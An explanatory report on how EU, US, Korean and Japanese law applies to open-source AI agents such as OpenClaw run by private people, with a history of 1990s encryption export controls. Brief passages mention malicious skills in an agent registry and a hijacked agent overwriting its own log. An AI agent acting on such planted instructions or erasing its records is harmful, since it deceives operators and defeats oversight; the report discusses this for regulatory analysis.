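# How national governments regulate open-source AI agents run by private individuals

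## What an open agent framework is and who is involved in running one

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose and carry out actions for a user, such as sending mail or running programs. An open agent framework is freely licensed code that turns a language model into an agent, and anyone may copy, change and run it. The person who installs the agent, gives it access to accounts and sets it to work is its operator. With most AI products, a company runs the software on its own servers, knows its customers and can quickly change the product for all of them. With an open framework, the operator may be a student running the agent on a laptop, and in the extreme case nobody else knows the agent exists.

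*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) argues that frameworks such as the EU AI Act suit agents that an organisation designs and supervises within its own boundaries, but fall short when individuals deploy agents independently, on all kinds of hardware, with no central orchestrator. OpenClaw, an Austrian programmer's spare-time project, made this a practical matter for governments when it spread around the world in the first weeks of 2026.

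### OpenClaw's origin, spread and ownership

Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw in late November 2025 under the name Warelay. It became CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot at the start of January. On 27 January 2026 he renamed it Moltbot, after Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, complained about its trademark. Three days later he settled on OpenClaw because Moltbot was awkward to say. Articles and security warnings from that winter refer to it as Clawdbot, Moltbot or OpenClaw.

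The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in mid-February that OpenClaw had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, less than three months after the first commit. A star is a bookmark on GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts the code. On 17 April, the project's GitHub page showed 359,370 stars and 73,120 forks, which are copies of a project that others develop separately. By 15 November, according to Trendshift's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026), it had about 394,500 stars and 87,800 forks, with 2,390 contributors. Growth in stars had slowed by then, with fewer than 5,000 added in two months, but the maintainers merged more than 31,000 changes in the same period.

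None of these numbers measures how many agents are running. GitHub records a fork when a user copies a project into an account there, even if nobody touches the copy again, but not when someone only downloads the code. Ruan gives a figure of more than two million monthly users for March 2026. In the summer, the foundation that now looks after the project wrote that there were "4.5 million new claws being born every week", but it didn't explain how it counted them.

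No organisation backed OpenClaw in its first months. Fortune (2026) reported that Steinberger was losing up to $10,000 a month on the server, and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was among those courting him. In mid-February he joined OpenAI instead. He said in his announcement that he did not want to build another large company and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. The foundation launched in July, with the software company Red Hat as a founding member.

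The OpenClaw Foundation is an American non-profit. Its launch statement names ten full-time staff, describes the University of Michigan as the largest donor and OpenAI as a major one, and leaves the technical decisions with Steinberger. In the OpenClaw FAQ, the foundation denies that donors own, control or direct the project. That may well be true formally, but one donor employs Steinberger and has given him a team to work on the product. It is more useful to a regulator that the official version now has a legal person behind it, with staff and a bank account.

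The foundation still has little control over copies of OpenClaw. The code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, share or sell it as long as they include the copyright notice. The licence has no clause for revoking this permission. If the foundation adopted stricter terms, they would apply only to new versions, and anyone could keep using and developing the last version released under the MIT licence.

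### One request, from chat message to action

An operator might use the messaging app Telegram to ask an agent to summarise this week's conversations and write to anyone still waiting for an answer. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same task as a typical use.

The message goes through Telegram's servers to the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the operator's computer or a rented server. The gateway connects to all the operator's chat apps, controls who may use them to give the agent orders, and adds the message to a session, the stored thread of earlier exchanges.

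Next the framework assembles what the model will read. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists a base prompt, a prompt about skills, files of standing context, and settings for the particular run. The operator can write the standing files in plain language, with one each for the agent's tone, its operating rules and facts it should remember. A skill is an add-on, often written by a stranger, that tells an agent how to do a task. It is a folder containing a text file of instructions. OpenClaw's *Skills* explains that the framework shows the model each skill's name, description and location, so that the model can open the full instructions when it needs them, in this case those for handling mail.

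The framework then sends the whole package to the model supplier, for instance Anthropic or OpenAI, as an API call (a request from one program to another company's service). The model returns text, which can include a request for a tool, such as one that searches the inbox for unanswered letters. The model cannot access the inbox itself, so the framework checks that the request has the right form, executes it with the operator's stored credentials and returns the result to the model in another call. This loop may repeat many times before the model has read the letters, drafted the answers and requested the mail tool to send them. The mail service receives a valid login, and the answers are sent from the operator's own address. Finally, the framework reports back through Telegram and saves the transcript on the machine where the gateway runs.

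OpenClaw runs on the operator's machine and works with any suitable model from any supplier. Admirers' nickname for it, "Claude with hands", is misleading on this point, which matters for regulation. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* dismisses the nickname as almost entirely wrong.

An agent also does not need a new message for each action. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, examined the source code in March 2026 and found a timer that wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, so it can act overnight on an instruction given a month earlier.

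### Who can see the agent, and who can stop it

Ten parties have a part in such a request, though some finish theirs long before the operator types a word. Five of them are intermediaries, meaning companies whose services the agent depends on: the code host, the skill registry, the model supplier, the cloud host and the messaging app. (OpenClaw's own registry, ClawHub, belongs to the project and not to a separate company.)

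| Party | What it can see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Public code and bug reports | His own further work; changes to the official version |
| Contributors | The same | Their own further work |
| Foundation | A daily update request, unless the operator disables it | Official releases |
| Code host (GitHub) | Accounts that publish or fork the code | The official repository and all forks on its site |
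| Skill author | Nothing, unless the skill sends data back | Further versions of the skill |
| Skill registry (ClawHub) | Publishers' accounts; some operators' lists of skills | Listings, downloads, publishers' accounts |
| Model supplier | Everything the framework sends to the model; the paying account | The operator's access to the model |
| Cloud host | The customer's account and payments; the server and its traffic | The server |
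| Messaging app | The account, and the messages unless end-to-end encryption hides them | The account |
| Operator | Everything on the machine | The agent |

The foundation receives very little information about OpenClaw installations. According to OpenClaw's telemetry documentation, the software sends one request a day to check for a newer version, and the request includes the current version, operating system and processor type. The OpenClaw server adds an approximate location, down to the city, and keeps the record for three months. No identifier links a request to an installation, a user or a device. Operators can turn the requests off with one setting, and the agent keeps running if a request fails. The server's response can include a short note, so the foundation can warn operators who left the check on, but it cannot stop their agents. It has more influence where an operator has turned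 on automatic updates, because the next official release then replaces the old code.

ClawHub has more power over the skills it lists. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* allows ClawHub's staff to remove a skill, block downloads, revoke access tokens and ban the publisher. They banned several accounts after Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported malicious skills in 2026. But an installed skill is a folder on the operator's disk, and it stays there after the listing is removed. ClawHub will often not know whom to warn, because under OpenClaw's *Telemetry* it receives reports of installed skills only from users who log in and run a synchronising command. Deleted skills can also survive in copies of the project's public GitHub archive of all skill versions, which users had forked 1,147 times by mid-April 2026. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* rules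 out patching by ClawHub and refers anyone who finds a flaw to the skill's publisher, who may be known only by an account name.

GitHub, an American company, hosts all 87,800 forks and could disable them, so their number does not prove that the code cannot be recalled. GitHub cannot reach copies on private disks, and there is no public count of those.

While the agent is running, only the operator knows more about it than the model supplier. OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* explains that the framework keeps its own records locally, but whatever it sends to a model goes to the supplier. The supplier can filter requests, refuse them or close the account, and the agent can do nothing without a model. However, the supplier has less control if the operator can switch to a competing model. OpenClaw's *Local models*, the official guide to running models at home, includes a configuration that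 uses a Claude model and switches to one on the operator's own computer if Claude is unavailable. An operator using this configuration might hardly notice that a supplier had cut off the account.

The mail service, shop or bank where the agent acts is also involved, though it is outside the chain. It can close the account that the agent uses, but the agent looks to it like a customer with a valid login. The operator has the fullest record of what the agent did and why, in files that the operator can edit. Ge adds that a hijacked agent could also overwrite the log.

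### Three standard setups

How many of these companies remain on the scene depends on how the operator installs the agent. Three cases cover most of the range.

In the hosted setup, the agent runs on a cloud company's server, where the operator installs it with one click. The cloud host, the model supplier and the messaging app company are all involved for as long as the agent runs. One company can fill all three roles. Tencent, which has announced services based on OpenClaw, rents out servers, develops language models and owns the messaging app WeChat. The hosted setup is for people without technical skills, and businesses saw the demand early. In February 2026, the company AI.com advertised what its founder called an "easy-to-use and secure implementation of OpenClaw" around the Super Bowl, although Willison found at the time that visitors could only reserve a name.

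In the API setup, the agent runs on a home computer and uses the internet to call a model run by a company. There is no longer a cloud host, so only the operator can switch off the machine itself. The model supplier and the messaging app are still involved, and the supplier has the operator's account and usually their payment details.

In the fully local setup, a forked agent and an open-weight model both run on a home computer. An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without its maker's involvement. The code host and the site that supplied the model are involved only in the download. After that, the only company that may still be involved is the messaging app's provider, because chat traffic passes through its servers. An operator can avoid this by using OpenClaw's built-in chat page or a terminal window instead. The local setup also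 lacks any filters that a model supplier applies to its customers' requests.

This last setup has been too expensive for most people, but it is becoming more affordable. The May 2026 version of the OpenClaw guide recommended at least two top-specification Mac Studio computers or an equivalent rig, costing $30,000 or more, for comfortable use. It described a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory as suitable only for lighter work. In August, NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* gave instructions for using cards with that much memory to run an open-weight model from the Chinese Qwen family. NVIDIA sells the cards, so it has an interest in encouraging this use. The software has also become easier to set up. Since OpenClaw's September release, *v2026.9.2*, a guided setup picks a local model to suit the computer and checks that it can use tools. The number of operators who run a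 local model is unknown, because the daily update request does not include the model's name.

### Four questions for any measure

A regulatory measure can affect an agent's behavior if it binds someone who can change that behavior and whom the authority can find and penalize.

1. Does the measure name someone who exists? A duty on "the company offering the agent" has an addressee in the hosted setup and none in the fully local one. Before July 2026 a duty on the organisation behind OpenClaw would have had none anywhere.

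2. Can the authority find them? Model suppliers and cloud hosts have offices. Operators mostly come to light through an account with one of those companies, or through carelessness: Ruan cites a count by the security firm SecurityScorecard of more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations, in 82 countries, that were visible from the public internet. Such a scan yields network addresses and not names, and it misses every operator who closed the door.

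3. Can it sanction them? This often turns on borders. A fine from Beijing or Brussels troubles an American foundation only as far as the foundation has money, staff or partners there.

4. Do existing copies keep working if they obey? Here the regulator hopes for a no. The foundation could delete the official repository this afternoon, in full obedience to a court, and every installed copy would still answer its operator in the evening. A cloud host that obeys an order to shut down a server does stop the agent on it, at least until the operator installs another elsewhere.

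This test applies to five kinds of government measure. Registration requires someone to register a service, model or agent with an authority. In China, services register their algorithms or models, which is called filing. A usage ban prohibits certain people or organizations from running the agent, as China began to do in March 2026 for state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks. Platform duties require intermediaries to check, block or report what passes through their services. Voluntary commitments are promises, technical standards and guidance that developers, companies and operators follow without being legally required to. Liability makes an operator, author or company pay for harm the agent has caused.

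## Whether AI laws outside China cover a private person with an agent

A private person who runs an agent for their own affairs has almost no duties under the AI laws of the European Union, the United States, South Korea or Japan. EU law explicitly excludes personal use. The American state laws apply to developers of the largest models, South Korea's law applies to businesses, and Japan's contains no penalties. In the EU, this changes if the person uses the agent for work or makes money by supplying it to others, though it is not always easy to tell when that has happened.

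### Provider and deployer in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A deployer uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Both definitions, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in full, include natural persons. In July 2026 an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), changed several clauses of the Act and moved some deadlines, but did not change these two definitions.

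A student in Lyon who runs OpenClaw on a laptop to sort her private mail is not a deployer, because the definition leaves out personal use. Article 2(10), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, confirms this by excluding the obligations of natural persons who deploy AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity". If she also lets the agent answer customers of her small translation business, she becomes a deployer for that part of its work. The software and the laptop are the same, and an outsider could not tell the two uses apart without reading her mail.

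Becoming a deployer gives her few duties at present. Article 26 contains the longest list of deployers' duties, but it covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, and does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 4 requires deployers to support AI literacy among their staff, and she has no staff. Article 50(4) requires them to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest, so it does not cover a letter to a customer.

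Article 2(10), though, exempts private users only from the obligations of deployers. A person can become a provider without giving the system to anyone, because the definition of putting into service includes supply "for own use in the Union". On a strict reading, someone who builds an agent at home under their own name could be a provider. The Act's open-source exclusion would not clearly help, since it covers systems "released" under an open licence and a private build has not been released. A regulator would have little reason to insist on this reading, because it would burden someone who builds an agent more than someone who downloads the same agent ready-made.

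### When sharing a modified agent makes someone a provider

Suppose the student rewrites part of OpenClaw, gives her fork a new name and uploads it to GitHub. She has now developed something under her own name, so whether she is a provider depends mainly on whether she has placed it on the market. Under the Act, this means supplying it for the first time in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Free supply can count as commercial activity, so a company that gives away an app to win customers is covered. A free upload unconnected to any business probably is not. Recital 103, which concerns open-source components, supports this view because it states that offering them through an open repository does not in itself amount to monetisation.

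A hobbyist would lose the EU AI Act's open-source exemption if she sold her fork or charged a monthly fee to run it for other people. Paid help is harder to classify. Recital 103 of the Act counts technical support as a way of monetising a component. The European Commission's March 2026 draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act is more lenient, and lets a publisher sell optional training and installation help without placing the free software on the market. A hobbyist who earns a few hundred euros by helping people install her fork could therefore fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act but arguably still be covered by the AI Act.

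Changing the model as well as the framework makes little difference to a hobbyist's legal position. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than fine-tuning at home requires.

Under Article 25, a person also becomes a provider by changing the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk, for instance by setting up an agent to rank job applicants for an employer. The original provider then no longer counts as that system's provider, but it must give the new provider documentation, information about known failures and technical access. The amended Article 25(2) waives this duty if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.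 If the OpenClaw Foundation counts as a provider, one sentence in its documentation might be enough to avoid the duty.

### The open-source exclusion and its exceptions

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems or as systems that fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 5 lists banned practices. Article 50, which matters more for agents, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also give generated text, images, sound and video a machine-readable mark. The law firm Orrick, in *The EU AI Act* (2024), calls the open-source exemption "surprisingly limited".

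An agent that chats with strangers and drafts letters appears to fall under both parts of Article 50. A company that markets a version of OpenClaw in the EU therefore cannot avoid these duties by relying on the MIT licence. The open-source exclusion is most useful to people who commercially supply an open system that neither talks to anyone nor generates content, and few agents fit that description. A hobbyist with a free fork has a better defence, which is that she has not placed anything on the market.

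It is also debatable whether OpenClaw is an AI system before someone connects a model to it. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and OpenClaw leaves that inference to the model. One view is that the foundation publishes a component, and the operator completes the system by adding a model. The opposite view is that the foundation supplies an agent that is complete except for the model. This has become easier to argue since September, when OpenClaw's guided setup began choosing a local model for the user.

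Article 25(4) of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The rule exempts people who make tools, services, processes or components publicly accessible under an open licence. If a recruitment company built a high-risk product on OpenClaw, the foundation would not have to make such an agreement with the company. The July amendments made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by a fine, so the exemption now also removes that risk. The exemption does not extend to general-purpose models. Its list of exempt items also omits complete AI systems, although the duty covers their suppliers, so the foundation would have reason to prefer that OpenClaw be classed as a component.

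### Which duties apply in December 2026

The July amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for chatbots and generated content. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately with the rules on marking generated content, while older systems had until 2 December.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Whom it binds in the case of an agent |
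|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Providers and deployers |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Providers |
| Marking generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | Providers |
| Ban on AI-generated child abuse material and intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 | Providers and deployers |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | Providers and deployers |
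| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Providers and deployers |

The AI Act's newest ban, which concerns intimate images, shows how far the exclusion for personal use goes. A provider may not supply a system intended to make such images, or one that foreseeably makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban on use applies only to deployers who use a system for that purpose. A person who makes an intimate image of an acquaintance at home, for private reasons, is not a deployer, so the Act does not cover what they do. Criminal law may still apply, and the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union leave it untouched. The recitals also limit what a publisher must do when users get around the safeguards. Corrective measures must be reasonable given how the publisher distributed the system, for example as an open-source release. A publisher therefore probably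 does not have to correct copies on private disks if it cannot change them.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and the OpenClaw Foundation

The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's cybersecurity law for hardware and software products. It puts its main duties on manufacturers, who must assess a product's risks, fix its vulnerabilities for as long as people are likely to use it, and report attacks. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026 and allows 24 hours for the first notice, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

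The Commission approved guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance is not binding, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* notes that formal adoption must wait until all the language versions are ready. Its treatment of open-source software is still fairly clear. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), responsibility lies with whoever publishes the software and has primary control over its development and releases. Contributors without that control have no duties, which exempts nearly everyone who has contributed to OpenClaw. A maintainer who charges for the software is a manufacturer, but the law does not cover a natural person who gives it away.

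Donations do not usually change this, even if they exceed the project's costs. They do if they work as a price, as in the Commission's March draft's example of a publisher who supplies new versions and security updates only to donors. The Cyber Resilience Act therefore requires nothing of the student with the free fork, even if her code is unsafe.

Organisations that give software away can count as open-source software stewards, a new category. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* quotes the definition in Article 3(14). A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, whose purpose is to provide sustained and systematic support for developing particular open-source products. These products must be intended for commercial activities, and the steward must ensure their viability. An individual cannot be a steward, so OpenClaw could not have had one before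 July 2026.

The foundation appears to meet every part of this test. In its launch statement, OpenClaw says the foundation exists to protect and steward the project, and promises governance, stable funding and pay for its maintainers. The software is also plainly intended for commercial use. Microsoft has built its Scout agents on OpenClaw's technology, NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs the software with one command, and the foundation has convened a council on deployment in companies. The foundation also does not appear to be a manufacturer, because under the Commission's draft, a non-profit does not place its open-source software on the market, even if it earns money from it, as long as it uses all earnings after costs for its non-profit aims.

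Steinberger's role could complicate this, because he still makes the technical decisions and the guidance holds whoever controls releases responsible. If a regulator decided that he, not the foundation, was responsible for the software, it would be dealing with an individual who charges nothing. But the foundation employs the engineers and exists to keep the project going, so it would be hard to argue that the foundation only observes the project.

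A steward's duties would be modest. According to the European Commission, a steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities, and report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. These duties are in Article 24, which did not take effect early, so as the law is written they start in December 2027. Authorities can then require a steward to correct its failures but cannot fine it. Better handling of vulnerabilities would help operators who install official updates, but not someone running an old fork.

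Companies that build products on OpenClaw have more obligations. A manufacturer must exercise due diligence over open-source parts and make its own product comply, although it is not responsible for the separate compliance of each part. The law also distinguishes software that users install from services they reach over the internet, and according to Orrick, software that runs remotely is regularly outside its scope. The law may therefore not cover a hosted agent, even though it would cover the same agent if the company sold it for installation at home.

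### American laws on frontier models

The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose models), but an individual operator falls far below those laws' thresholds.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, such a model. "Person" can mean an individual, but an individual could not realistically reach that threshold on a home computer. At 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, roughly what a good home graphics card can do, training would take about 32,000 years. Downloading a frontier model and fine-tuning it does not make someone its developer, because the developer must have supplied the computing power.

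The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing information about a new model and reporting critical safety incidents. A person who only runs an agent is in neither group.

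New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same $500 million revenue threshold. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and follows the same pattern, but adds yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. All three laws can affect the company whose model an agent calls. But that company can comply fully while an operator's agent deletes the wrong files, because the laws address much larger harms.

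Much less is known about the federal system for reviewing models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and traces it to Executive Order 14409, which the Trump administration issued in June. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework. Conner asks which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a system would presumably bind the companies that make models, not the people who run agents. It could still affect operators indirectly by delaying or preventing the release of an open-weight model, though it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

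### How developers got an age-checking law changed

California has also had to decide how to treat widely copied software in a law that is not about AI. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes the state's Digital Age Assurance Act, enacted in 2025 as AB 1043. The act requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age or birth date at account setup and to pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but many versions of the free operating system Linux come from volunteers and have no central accounts. The law also seemed to hold responsible even people who had only contributed code to an operating system or an app.

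Open-source organisations, developers and users warned that small projects might have to stop serving people in California. Legislators responded with a revising bill, AB 1856. It applies the duties only to complete consumer applications and operating systems, so component developers are not covered. Its definition of "operating system provider" also excludes anyone who distributes software under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado adopted a similar approach. Slater adds that such changes depend on open-source projects having people with the legal and technical knowledge to take part in legislation, and many projects have no such people.

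California's revised exemption depends on the licence, while the one in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act depends mainly on whether someone supplies the software commercially. A licence is easier to check, but it doesn't depend on the distributor's size, so a rich company that gives away its operating system under an open licence could qualify along with volunteers. If a legislature copied California's wording into a law on agents, OpenClaw's MIT licence would qualify.

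### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has applied since 22 January 2026, regulates AI business operators, meaning those who develop AI or use it to offer products and services as a business. Individuals can count as operators, but only if they do business. People who only use an AI product have no duties under the law. Businesses must tell users in advance when a service relies on generative or high-impact AI, and must label generated content. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The law could therefore cover a hobbyist who sold an agent service to Koreans, but not one who ran an agent at home.

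Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 covers private people who run agents, but gives them no specific duties. It calls on citizens to take an interest in AI and try to cooperate with government policy, and on businesses to cooperate. The government can investigate harmful uses and give guidance, but the law contains no bans, fines or other penalties.

### For and against the exemptions

The best argument for exempting authors is that they cannot do what a duty would require. Slater objects to laws that assume one company develops a product, distributes it and controls it afterwards. He wants duties to match what a person knows and controls, not a blanket exemption for open software. OpenClaw's authors neither know about nor control the copies that people run. To monitor their use, they would have to build the central control that the project was meant to avoid, and anyone could remove it from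 a fork. Volunteers might reasonably stop publishing instead, and users would then lose software that lets them keep their data on their own machines.

The argument for exempting private users is different, because an authority would often have to inspect their computers and read their correspondence to check whether they had complied. Legislators have good reason to avoid that when the likely harm is small or falls on the user.

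The harm from an agent often falls on someone other than the person running it. An agent can write to strangers, buy things and publish material from an account that looks human, and the people it deals with have not agreed to take part. Ruan's criticism that the AI Act does not suit agents run by individuals is fair on this point. The exclusion for personal use depends on the purpose of the activity, not on how many outsiders it affects. A person could use an agent to send ten thousand letters in a private feud and still argue that the activity was personal. Courts have read a similar exception in data protection law narrowly and might do the same here, but the AI Act sets no limit on the number of people affected.

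Slater's principle also counts against exempting operators. If duties should follow knowledge and control, operators should have some, since they have the most of both. There is a strong case for exempting authors and contributors, but the reasons for exempting operators are mostly privacy and the cost of enforcement.

A narrow law might avoid most of these drawbacks by requiring anyone whose agent writes to strangers to disclose that an agent is writing. An OpenClaw operator could comply by adding a line to the agent's file of standing instructions, although the model might not always follow it. Authorities would learn of violations mainly from recipients' complaints and would catch few people who hid their identity. The requirement would still give honest operators a rule to follow, which they now lack.

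### The three setups under EU and US rules

A private person who uses the agent only for personal affairs has no duties under these laws, however the agent is set up. The setup does affect whether a company with duties is still involved while the agent runs.

| Setup | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | The host, if it supplies the agent under its own name; the model supplier | The model supplier, if it exceeds the thresholds |
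| API | The model supplier | The model supplier, if it exceeds the thresholds |
| Fully local | No company while the agent runs; the model's maker at release | No company while the agent runs; the model's maker at release, if it exceeds the thresholds |

In the hosted setup, a cloud company that sells a ready-made agent under its own brand in the EU is a provider under the AI Act. It must ensure that people who deal directly with the agent know it is an AI and that generated content is marked. Because the company has an office and controls the server, this is the one case in which the Act can change how a private person's agent behaves. A host that only rents out a server with an installation script, and leaves the rest to the customer, has a better argument that the Act's provider duties do not apply to it. In the United States, the state frontier laws do not apply to a host that has trained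 no frontier model.

In the API setup, the EU requires suppliers of general-purpose models, wherever they are based, to document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Suppliers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. California's law has a similar aim for the largest developers. None of these rules requires the supplier to check whether a customer's agent identifies itself honestly. The OpenClaw Foundation will probably also have steward duties from December 2027. These may make the official code safer but will not give the foundation control over the student's laptop.

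In the fully local setup, the maker of an open-weight model may have had duties when it released the model. The EU exempts open models from some documentation requirements unless they are among the most powerful. If the fork's author gave it away and earns nothing from it, neither EU law is likely to require anything of them. The American laws do not mention fork authors. An authority that received a complaint about such an agent could identify the operator, perhaps from the mail account, but the operator would have broken none of these AI laws.

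## What export controls on cryptography achieved against published code

In the 1990s the United States tried to keep encryption software from leaving the country by treating it as a weapon. The controls failed against code that people had already published, and prosecutors never charged the best-known author of such code. The controls worked much better against companies, which for years sold weakened products to the rest of the world. Open agent frameworks are as easy to copy as encryption programs were, but most agents, unlike those programs, stop working if they lose access to a company's model.

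### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the State Department kept a list of munitions that included encryption software along with tanks and missiles. An exporter had to register with the department as an arms supplier and then apply for a licence, naming the recipient and the intended use. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, reviewed the applications. A wilful violation could bring ten years in prison and a $1 million fine.

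The rules did not restrict use at home. An American could encrypt a letter to another American as strongly as the software allowed.

A licence of this kind suited a company with a known product and a known customer, but not a programmer who wanted to put code on the internet and had no recipient to name. The regulations exempted technical data in the public domain, such as the contents of a library book. But the State Department classed encryption software as an article, not as data, so publishing a program did not free it from control.

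### PGP and the investigation of Phil Zimmermann

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email, in June 1991. Friends uploaded it to bulletin boards and to Usenet, a network of discussion groups available in many countries. Volunteers abroad soon joined the work, and in September 1992 they released version 2.0 from the Netherlands and New Zealand, where the United States could do little to enforce its export law.

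Customs agents first questioned Zimmermann in February 1993, after the program had spread around the world. A federal grand jury in California then considered whether the 1991 posting was an illegal export. In January 1996 the US attorney's office announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the posting, and gave no reasons. The case would have been hard to prove, because Zimmermann had not uploaded the program to Usenet himself and prosecutors would have had to show that he wilfully exported it.

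Even a conviction would not have removed PGP from computers abroad. During the investigation, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology distributed a new version to people who confirmed that they were in the United States or Canada, and copies soon appeared on European servers.

The investigation left Zimmermann under threat of prison for three years, and he relied on a defence fund for his legal bills. Other projects responded by moving their encryption work out of the country. Debian, a volunteer-made version of Linux, kept its encryption packages on servers outside the United States, and OpenBSD, another free operating system, advertised that it came from Canada. The rules influenced where people wrote and stored the code but did little to limit who could get it.

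### The book and the disk

Phil Karn, an American engineer, showed that US export controls treated the same code differently in print and on disk. In early 1994 he asked the State Department to classify *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several encryption programs. The department replied that the book was in the public domain and that he could export it freely. Karn then asked about a floppy disk with the same code. In May 1994 the department decided that the disk was a defence article, partly because each program was in its own file and was easy to turn into working software.

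Karn sued, and in 1996 a federal judge in Washington dismissed the case, holding that the Arms Export Control Act barred courts from reviewing what was on the munitions list. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that source code was speech, but still upheld the restriction because the government was concerned with what the code could do rather than any idea it expressed. An appeals court sent the case back after the rules changed, and it ended without a final answer.

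PGP's supporters used this distinction. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later Zimmermann's company printed the code for version 5.0, more than 6,000 pages, and shipped the volumes to Europe. About 70 volunteers, led by a Norwegian programmer, spent over 1,000 hours scanning the pages and correcting the errors. They then released an international edition, whose source code had left the United States legally in printed form. By then the export rules explicitly exempted printed source code but not electronic source code, though the government reserved the right to restrict print that a machine could easily scan.

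### Is code speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, especially against prior restraint, meaning a rule that requires people to get official permission before they publish. If source code is speech, requiring an export licence to post it online looks like a prior restraint.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had written an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. In 1992 the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In 1996 a district judge held first that source code was speech, and later that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1997 she ruled the same way on the rules that had replaced them.

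In May 1999 the appeals court for the western states agreed by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that they had no firm deadline for deciding applications, and that applicants could not go to court. It pointed out that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and rejected the argument that code loses protection because a computer can also run it. The ruling did not extend to object code, the form that a machine runs, and it did not treat all software as expressive. The dissenting judge thought that encryption code was mainly a tool.

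People who say that American courts have declared code to be speech usually have this ruling in mind, but it was in force for less than five months. In September 1999 the appeals court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion. The government then relaxed its rules, and the larger panel never decided the case. In 2003 the district judge dismissed the rest of the case after the government said it would not enforce the rules against Bernstein's work.

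The ruling in Peter Junger's case has lasted longer. Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The government allowed him to export a printed chapter containing the code, but not the electronic version. In 1998 a district judge ruled against Junger on the grounds that source code is mainly functional. The appeals court disagreed in April 2000 and held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a means of exchanging ideas about programming. The court added that the government may still regulate what code does if the regulation serves a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Because the export rules had changed by then, the court sent the case back without deciding whether the old ones had been lawful.

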